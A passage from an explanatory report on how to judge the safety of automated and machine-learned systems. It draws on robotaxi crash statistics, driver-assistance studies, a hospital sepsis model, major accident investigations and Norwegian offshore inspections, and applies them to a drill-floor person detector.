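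Another objection is that many of the taxis are empty, so they have no occupants who could be injured. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at all operators and found that somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the figure rose to 44%, so by this estimate empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

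Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer to the claim that the benefit is illusory. But a private car does not need to drive empty between passengers. If a taxi drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile is a 64% reduction per passenger mile.

The most important objection for a safety case is that Waymo pools the miles of every software version it has ever run without a driver. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, because the next version may be much worse. Waymo answers that splitting the miles reduces statistical power, which is true but matters less for a fleet this large. Its taxis now drive nearly four million miles a week, enough to reset the odometer for injuries but not for deaths. If they all ran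 a new version, 2.5 million miles with no more than four injury crashes would show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. For serious crashes they would need about 14 million miles without one, which would take less than four weeks. For fatal crashes it would take most of a year.

People also help the taxis remotely when the cars get stuck. Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge the cars' safety without knowing what these helpers do. The published accident rates are for the cars and helpers together, so a company that cut the number of helpers could not rely on those rates.

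### What the mileage can say about deaths

Waymo's taxis had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, a higher rate than the American average of about one per 80 million.

With only two events, however, the true rate could be between about a seventh of that average and four and a half times it. The calculation also compares crashes with crashed vehicles. A fatal crash often involves several vehicles, and it counts in Waymo's total if any of them is a Waymo. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in almost three fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so Waymo's two would be slightly better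 than average.

At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most three were fatal. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The human rate also includes driving on faster roads, which probably biases the comparison in Waymo's favor.

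The fleet has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but their figure assumed no deaths. With two deaths, the same formula gives about 580 million miles. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

The disagreement is largely about whether serious injuries can stand in for deaths. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on a serious-injury rate about a tenth of the human one. That would normally be strong evidence about deaths, because the same collisions cause both. Liu suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier because passengers may not wear seat belts, and somebody was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo's counts by city are consistent with its three serious crashes including the two fatal ones. If they do, two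 of the three killed somebody, compared with closer to one in ten among human drivers. Three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by 95% as well.

Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison than the general public. According to Gothamist, a July 2026 report by Open Plans, a New York campaign group, and Hunter College found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and ride-hail cars but 1.5 times their rate of serious or fatal crashes. The report also claims that these professional drivers' serious crash rate is a fourteenth of the average New York vehicle's. City Journal objects that the two rates use different definitions of a serious crash, since the rate for all vehicles counts concussions and fractures that the taxi regulator's may leave out. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that the ratio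 of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

### Other operators

No comparable rate exists for most of Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 141 incidents involving Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that closed in 2024, and 53 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns, but could not calculate a rate for either. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used California's records to make a rough comparison in San Francisco, and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles there, but Waymo's record still should not be generalized to all driverless cars.

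Jang compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human drivers' crashes. In most of Jang's comparisons, the same is true of crashes involving no other vehicle. The mix does not measure how often crashes happen, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the comparison.

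Jang used a language model to read the operators' written accounts, and the results give reason for caution about data that operators supply. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other party, but the model reached the same conclusion from the operators' descriptions in only seven. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for that part of the analysis.

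### Driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking, which monitors the road ahead and brakes if the driver fails to, has an even longer record. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017), an IIHS study, compared cars that had the optional system with the same models without it. It used police-reported crashes in 22 American states and measured exposure in insured vehicle years. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front half as often as cars without the system, a statistically significant difference. A warning alone cut these crashes by 27%.

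People who pay extra for a safety option may drive more carefully anyway, and Cicchino could control for only some of the differences between drivers. But the finding has held up since the system became standard equipment. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the regulator reported that the reduction had grown from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

The benefit depends on lighting. In a later study of systems that also recognise pedestrians, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino found 27% fewer crashes with pedestrians overall, but no reduction on dark roads without street lights. A contractor's camera may have a similar limitation on a badly lit deck.

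Partial automation steers the car and keeps its distance while the driver supervises. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW models and found little evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than emergency braking and similar features already do. Some of the equipped Nissans crashed less often, but they also did so on slower roads, where drivers would rarely have had the system on. David Harkey, the institute's president, described partial automation as a convenience feature.

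Both systems rely on similar sensors and software, so the difference probably lies in what they leave the driver to do. With emergency braking, people drive as before, and the system acts only after they have failed. If it misses an obstacle, they are usually no worse off than without it. With partial automation, the system drives and people have to notice when it fails, which they do badly in experiments. Partial automation also had fewer crashes to prevent, because the cars in these studies already had emergency braking and because many drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, where crashes are relatively rare.

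A person detector on a drill floor works like emergency braking if the driller still checks the zone before every movement. If the driller comes to rely on the detector and only glances up occasionally, the arrangement is closer to partial automation, even though the detector is the same. Its record in the first role would not support a claim about the second.

### Aircraft, robots and hospital alerts

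Nobody can separate the effect of automation on airliner safety from that of other improvements, though people often cite airliners as proof that automation works. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety: A Whole New World?*, calculated from worldwide accident records that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. In Airbus's yearly accident statistics, the latest of four generations of jets, in which computers keep the pilot within safe limits, has the fewest fatal accidents per flight. But Airbus sells these aircraft, and engines, weather radar, training and accident investigation improved over the same decades. No airline flew the new aircraft with the old training for comparison. The automation was also conventional software with written requirements.

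Industrial robots were mostly conventional too. *Industrial robots, Workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American regions where robots spread quickly with those where they spread slowly. A typical difference in exposure to robots (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. The regions with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems, perhaps because people feared for their jobs. Similar data from Germany showed no such effect on mental health.

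*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in those with robots. Robots had taken over much of the walking and carrying, and workers had to pick items faster and repeat the same movements.

A hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is the clearest example of a learned component that did worse in use than its developer had reported. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold the model to hospitals and reported an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

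In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals had already bought. Across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, its area under the ROC curve was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

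A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests one reason. The model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Its predictions seem to have relied on signs that doctors were already treating an infection. A company could make the same mistake by testing a person detector on recordings in which colleagues are already waving and pointing.

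Epic disputed the Michigan findings, then revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. The original version may still have helped in some settings, since whether a system helps depends on more than its accuracy score. In a randomised trial with 598 patients in an American emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average when staff saw the model's alerts, and after 3.0 hours when they did not. A pharmacist there also received the alerts and could act on them.

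A drilling contractor will find no comparable figures for its own industry. Oil and gas companies pool data on injuries per hour worked and on failure rates of equipment such as valves and gas detectors. Neither dataset separates sites with learned components from sites without them, or records how often such a component failed when it had to act.

### Safer on average

Waymo claims to be safer than the overall population of human drivers in the places where it operates. Some people want to make this the criterion for release, arguing that waiting for a perfect machine leads to avoidable deaths every year. Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled this for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for much safer ones. But applying the criterion requires evidence that the cars are slightly safer, and a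 new fleet has not driven enough miles to provide it.

The average for human drivers is also a low standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". To decide whether to release its software, Waymo compares it in simulation with a sober driver who is looking at the danger.

A low average accident rate can hide a new kind of accident. Driverless cars have driven into flood water and past stopped school buses, which few attentive people would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of human drivers' injury crashes involve somebody getting off a school bus, and that a driverless fleet has ten times as many of these crashes per mile. Adding them to Waymo's present rate would raise it from 0.67 to about 1.05 injury crashes per million miles, which would still be 72% below the human rate. Injury rates also don't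 reveal a dangerous fault until it hurts somebody, so the company has to count the stopped school buses its cars pass as well as the injuries they cause.

Automation can also shift the risk to other people. In Cicchino's first study, cars with a warning and automatic braking were 20% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the driver behind expected. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò and colleagues, 2017) found that early driverless test cars were also rear-ended about twice as often as conventional cars. Waymo now seems to have solved this problem. Teoh and colleagues found that its cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

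Robotaxis may also increase traffic. Koopman would judge them by deaths per head of population instead of deaths per mile. At Waymo's present injury rate, injury crashes would increase overall only if each human-driven mile that a taxi replaced brought nearly five extra taxi miles, which seems unlikely. For a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers, a quarter of an extra mile would be enough.

The average accident rate is still useful, because a company will rarely have a good reason to run a system that is more dangerous than the people it replaces. But a company whose system is safer on average still has to fix a fault it knows about, particularly if the people the fault endangers, such as children at a bus stop, never agreed to the risk.

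### What field data add to a safety case

Field data can test a safety case's assumptions sooner than its conclusion. On 100 rigs, a month of recordings would show how often people enter the zone and how often the lens is dirty. If the safety case is based on one entry a day and the crews make twenty, somebody has to redo the calculation, even if nobody has been hurt. Records from service can also reveal hazards that nobody listed and give the assessor of the next version a better starting point.

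Injuries are far too infrequent for accident rates to show quickly whether a machine-learned component has improved safety. Suppose a pipe handler injures somebody once in 20 rig-years, so that a contractor with 100 rigs expects five injuries a year, and a person detector would halve this. After a year with the detector, the contractor would have only a 29% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence. After four years the chance would be about 79%, provided nobody had retrained the model, changed the pipe handler or replaced half the crew in the meantime. Near misses are more common and could reveal an improvement sooner, but the contractor would have to argue that they rise and fall with injuries.

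Accident rates come too late to inform a first deployment, because people have to be exposed to the system before anyone can count injuries. Waymo uses its crash rates as a check after release and bases the release decision on a safety case. A trial on live video, with the existing guard still controlling the stop, postpones some of the exposure, but it only measures how often the detector misses people, not how the crew will behave once they trust it.

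## What accident investigations found

It takes years to collect enough data to estimate an accident rate, but a single accident can show that a claim in a safety case was false. Investigators recover recordings, interview staff and reconstruct the sequence of events, sometimes to a tenth of a second. Anyone writing a safety case for a drill-floor camera can ask which claim in such a document each accident would have shown to be false.

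### A hazard left open on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage without automatic fire suppression. The aircraft dated from the 1960s and had no machine-learned components, but it did have a recent safety case.

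Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that the original manufacturers wrote the aircraft's safety case for several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the base that flew the Nimrods took part, and few people there knew that it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, had not been properly dealt with. According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left "open" or "unclassified".

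The claim that somebody had dealt with every known hazard was false, and checking it required little engineering. A reviewer with the full hazard log could have counted the open entries, and the mechanics could have described the fuel leaks, which went back to the 1970s.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, keep them short, and give crews and mechanics a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the aircraft is safe. On the drill floor, giving crews a major role would mean asking them what they do when a pipe jams. If they climb over the fence to free it, the layout drawings are no longer good evidence that nobody can reach the pipe without crossing the protected line.

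### People as the last safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car had a person at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

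| Seconds before impact | The system's classification of the woman | The system's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None; the car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | A plan to steer around it |
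| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Engineers normally use a learned component for this kind of classification, though the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. The changing labels did much of their harm because Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the system changed its class. Without those positions, the system could not calculate which way the woman was moving, so it often treated her as standing still. The system also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this situation.

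Another rule delayed the braking. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the system waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. If its permitted braking could then no longer prevent the crash, it did not brake hard merely to soften the impact. The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the one-second wait, which is the best-known detail of the accident. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and had to build up to this gradually. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits as soon as the emergency began, without the wait, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. By the same calculation, the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 22 mph.

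The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British centre Thatcham Research, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

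That left only the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It rarely reviewed recordings of its operators, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use.

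A safety case for this car would have relied on the claim that the operator would stay attentive and take over whenever the software could not handle a situation. For 70 years, vigilance experiments had given good reason to doubt that claim.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which would have looked like strong evidence of safety. If those runs are treated as independent trials without such a crash, they would support a claim, at 95% confidence, of fewer than one such crash in about 16,700 runs. But they tested the car and its crew together, and the earlier runs had a crew of two. Once Uber removed the second person, it had far less evidence about how safe the car was with a crew of one.

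The Boeing 737 MAX relied on the same kind of claim, although it involved professional pilots and no machine learning. A conventional program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. It used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a false reading also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

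Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report on Flight 610 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct a misfire. The assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong. The aircraft had developed the same fault the day before, when a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Someone could have cited that flight as evidence for Boeing's assumption.

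The NTSB explained in a separate 2019 report why Boeing's tests had not exposed the problem. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause it. That failure also makes the control column shake and triggers conflicting warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots on the accident flights had to diagnose several problems at once, while the test pilots had only one. A contractor would make the same mistake if it tested how fast the driller presses the stop button with no other alarms sounding.

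Change control also failed. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not conclude that the more powerful function needed a second sensor. How much the pilots contributed is still disputed. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB objected that it included too little about the crew's performance.

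The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in March 2025 had almost no time to take over. The car was on a Chinese motorway at night with its driver assistance on when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. It hit a concrete barrier, and three students died. The details come from a timeline that Xiaomi published on 1 April 2025, so they deserve less weight than an independent finding. The car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour when the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, at roughly 97 kilometres an hour.

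Even if the driver had braked fully at the instant of the warning, the car would have needed about four seconds and 65 metres to stop from that speed. The claim that the driver can take over in time was therefore probably false for this barrier at this speed, however attentive the driver was. The car recognised the barrier too late, presumably using learned software. Xiaomi also said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to objects such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so drivers could not rely on it at roadworks.

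### Responses that were not safe

A safety function has to do something once it has detected a problem, and its designers can be wrong about which action is safe.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (IoT M2M Council) reports that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before that first collision. The taxi then hit her and stopped. But it classified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after one. It dragged her 20 feet while she was pinned underneath (Fortune, 2024).

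After most minor collisions, a car is safer pulled over than standing in traffic. That claim needed an exception for when a person is under the car, and the taxi could not reliably tell that someone was there. A pipe handler could have the same defect if it stops on contact and then automatically returns to its parking position, because the worker it hit may be caught in it. It would be safer for the machine to stay where it is until someone has checked whether the worker is caught.

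California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, as Cruise reported, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Staff had played or tried to play a video of the dragging for officials, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it.

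The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted, in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine. By then many of its leaders had lost their jobs and the company had cut 24% of its workforce (Koopman (2024)).

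Regulators who rely on safety cases depend on companies to report evidence against themselves. If a company's account of an accident omits the worst 20 feet, an assessor has little reason to trust the number of failed test versions it reports.

In the incident behind Waymo's flood recall, the car detected the danger but responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

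More training images of floods might have changed little here, because the detection worked. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions on the same day by stopping its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the form on 6 May. Until that remedy was ready, the safety claim depended on weather forecasts and maps, which also have errors.

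### The same mistake in seven cars

Waymo's other recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned roadworks on freeways. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, its taxis drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to deal better with closures. On 18 May seven of its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips from 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

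According to the recall form, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The first would be a bad decision and the second a failure of perception, but it is unclear from the wording how often each occurred. Waymo left the field for the cause empty on both recall forms.

The measures Waymo took after the Phoenix events did not prevent the events near San Francisco, so a company with many identical detectors should test a repair in more places than the one where the fault appeared. Seven cars running the same program also made the same mistake at the same kind of closure in one day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. Similarly, if a hundred rigs use the same model, a new type of rain gear could defeat every detector in the same week.

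A claim that the vehicles enter fewer than one in 100 closed lanes requires 299 encounters without an entry. A fleet of this size could soon collect them, but many would involve the same cones on the same night.

### How the causes compare

| Case | Part played by a learned component | Claim that was false | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod, 2006 | None | Somebody has dealt with every known hazard | Outsourced safety case, ageing aircraft |
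| Uber, 2018 | Probably: the classification kept changing | The operator takes over when the software cannot cope | Discarded positions, disabled brakes, no safety plan |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | None | Pilots quickly correct a misfire | Single sensor, function enlarged during development |
| Cruise, 2023 | Unclear: the car tracked the woman but misjudged the collision | Pulling over after a collision is safe | Incomplete reports to the authorities |
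| Xiaomi SU7, 2025 | Probably: late recognition of the barrier | The driver can take over in time | High speed at roadworks, limited emergency braking |
| Waymo, floods, 2026 | Detection worked | The car stops at water it cannot cross | Operating conditions too wide |
| Waymo, roadworks, 2026 | Possibly: failure to recognise the closure | The car keeps out of closed lanes | Wrong priorities, first measures insufficient |

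No learned component explains the outcome alone in any of the seven cases, and two cases involved no learned component. A recognition failure probably contributed to the Tempe and SU7 crashes, and possibly to the Waymo roadworks case. In three cases (Tempe, the 737 MAX and the SU7), people could not do what the designers expected of them. Management or change control failed in at least four. In four cases, the designers had not properly provided for the conditions the system met, such as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, a flood or a closed lane.

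These counts overlap and are not shares of the blame. In the Uber crash, each layer was a cause in the sense that repairing it might have prevented the death. If the software had recognised a pedestrian five seconds before impact and predicted her path, nobody would have learned about the disabled brakes or the phone. Few people would have learned about the classifier if the brakes had been enabled.

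The counts may also understate the role of machine learning, because management failures leave better evidence. Investigators can cite a memo, a missing plan or a rule that discards tracking history. When a model fails to recognise a closed lane, there may be no line of code to cite, and finding out which training images were missing takes access to the data and a lot of work. An empty cause field on a recall form can mean that nobody did this work, or that the company did it but did not publish the result.

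Seven cases cannot show how often such failures occur. A large share of them were management failures, but they were included because they were serious, famous or subject to a reporting duty, so the share among all failures may differ considerably. Offshore companies have no dedicated system for reporting incidents that involve AI, so nobody could compile even a list like this for drill floors.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look more telling than they were. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally, including excessive length, routine outsourcing and audits that checked only the process, but most aircraft with such safety cases did not catch fire. The faults are still worth correcting, but finding them in a contractor's documents would not show that its pipe handler is about to injure someone. To learn how much these faults raise the risk, researchers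 would have to examine safety cases for systems that never had an accident as closely as Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's.

Accident investigations do not cover the accidents that automation prevents. When an emergency brake stops a car before it hits a child, the car records at most a log entry, and no one investigates. A contractor could recover part of this information by saving the video whenever the detector stops the pipe for a real person. The contractor would then have to estimate how many of those people the pipe would have hit, since most would probably have stepped back in time.

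## What risk managers need to settle before adopting machine learning

Unlike accident investigators, inspectors can visit a company while its project is still being planned and changes are cheap. Havtil, Norway's offshore regulator, has followed the oil industry's use of new digital technology since 2018. Lootz and colleagues report what its staff learned from audits and from meetings with companies that develop or buy AI systems.

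### What inspectors found in Norwegian companies

Some of the developers and managers the inspectors met knew AI but not offshore work. They were unfamiliar with major accidents such as blowouts and gas explosions, and with the rule that a company must qualify new technology before using it. The inspectors found no requirement for these teams to be competent in risk assessment, and no plans to teach them about offshore operations.

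Many experts and leaders said their systems would be safe because a "human in the loop" would notice any failure and step in. Some seemed unaware of the research on how badly people do this. Future users sometimes joined a project late, or talked mostly about normal operation rather than how the system would have to perform in an accident. Safety delegates, who represent employees on safety matters, were frequently absent. Suppliers did not always tell buyers when they had changed a product, and it was sometimes unclear who would maintain it.

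Competition explains part of this. The chief executive of a major operating company said the biggest risk with AI is not using it, and Lootz and colleagues describe his view as representative of what they hear.

No company has reported an AI incident to Havtil, but the industry has no criteria for what counts as one, so the lack of reports is not very reassuring. If a driller stops the pipe by hand after the detector misses a colleague, the company will probably report a near miss with a pipe handler without mentioning the software.

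The paper offers good evidence that these weaknesses exist but little evidence of how common they are, because it gives no number of companies or audits and describes frequency with words like "many" and "sometimes". Havtil chooses its audits by risk, so troubled projects are probably overrepresented. The inspectors also met developers who knew a great deal about major accidents and were keen to qualify their systems properly. The paper does not link any of the weaknesses to an injury.

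Havtil has audited Novos, a system that Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, uses to automate drilling. According to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026), Havtil ordered the company in 2022 to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using the system. In September 2025 Equinor told the inspectors that it had kept Novos at the level "ready for first use", so the qualification had not progressed since the first audit. By then Equinor had installed Novos on further rigs or planned to do so. Havtil called this a serious breach and gave the company until 1 June 2026 to show that Novos could meet the requirements.

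Havtil audited Vår Energi's automated drilling and found three breaches, one of them in the qualification of technology. It judged the breaches serious both individually and together. Havtil also found four breaches at Aker BP's Yggdrasil development, which operators will run from a control room on land. These included breaches in the qualification of automated sequences and in employee participation in digital projects.

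The problem with qualification predates the current enthusiasm for AI. Offshore's *PSA audits North Sea Valhall drilling automation measures* describes an earlier Aker BP plan for five pipe-handling robots on the Valhall platform. In an audit that ended in January 2020, Havtil found no new breaches but wanted better documentation of the criteria for qualifying new technology. None of these audits dealt only with machine learning, and much of the technology may have been conventional. They suggest that some companies are weak at introducing any new technology. That weakness is more dangerous with a learned component, because the component is harder to check afterwards.

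### Two ways to find the systems that matter

*“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024) is a review of the field that Havtil commissioned from DNV. The reviewers expect AI to appear first in documents, program code and advice, and later in the control of lifting and drilling. They do not expect it in offshore safety functions soon, because the logic of these functions is fairly simple and a company would struggle to justify the extra complexity.

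The review is most useful on the problem of detection. Offshore safety depends on barriers (protection layers), and a barrier helps only if something activates it. Software that gives a wrong answer often raises no alarm, so a person or another system must notice the dangerous state without relying on that software. This is easy if a separate sensor can check a pressure against a limit. It is much harder if an operator has to work out from several screens that the process is drifting, especially if the screens use the same faulty data. The reviewers reasoned from literature and standards, not from failures they had observed.

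Equinor's safety specialists approach the same question through the company's existing barrier diagrams. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) distinguish three roles for AI. It can be a barrier itself, for example by shutting down equipment. It can affect a technical barrier, for example by monitoring the barrier's condition. It can also affect a safety-critical task, for example by helping operators diagnose a fault while hundreds of alarms are sounding.

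The framework helps a company notice systems that affect safety but that nobody thinks of as safety equipment. For example, a program that plans maintenance doesn't act on the stop circuit, but if it wrongly reports that the relay is healthy, the relay may stay broken for months. Ringstad and colleagues concede that practical tools for applying the framework still have to be developed.

Many companies would struggle to apply it today because they do not know which AI systems they have. PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*, a Vietnamese press report, describes a Havtil survey in which many firms lacked a full overview, particularly of AI inside suppliers' products. So the risk manager's first job is to make an inventory. For each system on it that could affect safety, the company then has eleven questions to settle:

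1. Does the task need machine learning?
2. Will the component advise people, control the machine or protect people from it?
3. What is the risk without it?
4. How much risk reduction does the company claim for it?
5. What protection remains if it fails?
6. In which conditions is it switched off?
7. Who supervises it, and can they?
8. What evidence must the supplier hand over?
9. Which changes trigger a new assessment?
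10. What does the company monitor and report?
11. Who can stop it?

### Whether to use it, and for what

A page of argument is enough to show that a light curtain is safe, but doing the same for a learned detector takes a research project. Norwegian rules also favour the simpler device where it is adequate. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to the companies it supervises, cites the duty to choose solutions that reduce uncertainty when knowledge about their effects is insufficient. An adequate answer to the first question names the part of the task that conventional devices cannot do, rather than pointing out that competitors are buying the system. On the drill floor, for example, a fence might block the work because crew members have to enter from several sides, and electronic tags might not protect visitors, who often forget them.

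How much the company has to prove depends on the component's role. Markussen and colleagues explain that the strict offshore software requirements apply to safety functions, while control systems are exempt because independent barriers are supposed to catch their errors. The company should describe the worst output the component could give and trace its effects, second by second, to the person or device that would prevent harm.

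Programs that only give advice need this treatment too. Suppose a program analyses data from the stop relay and recommends testing it every two years instead of every year. Following that recommendation would let a hidden fault last twice as long on average. This would roughly double the relay's probability of failure on demand (PFD), making the stop function about half as reliable.

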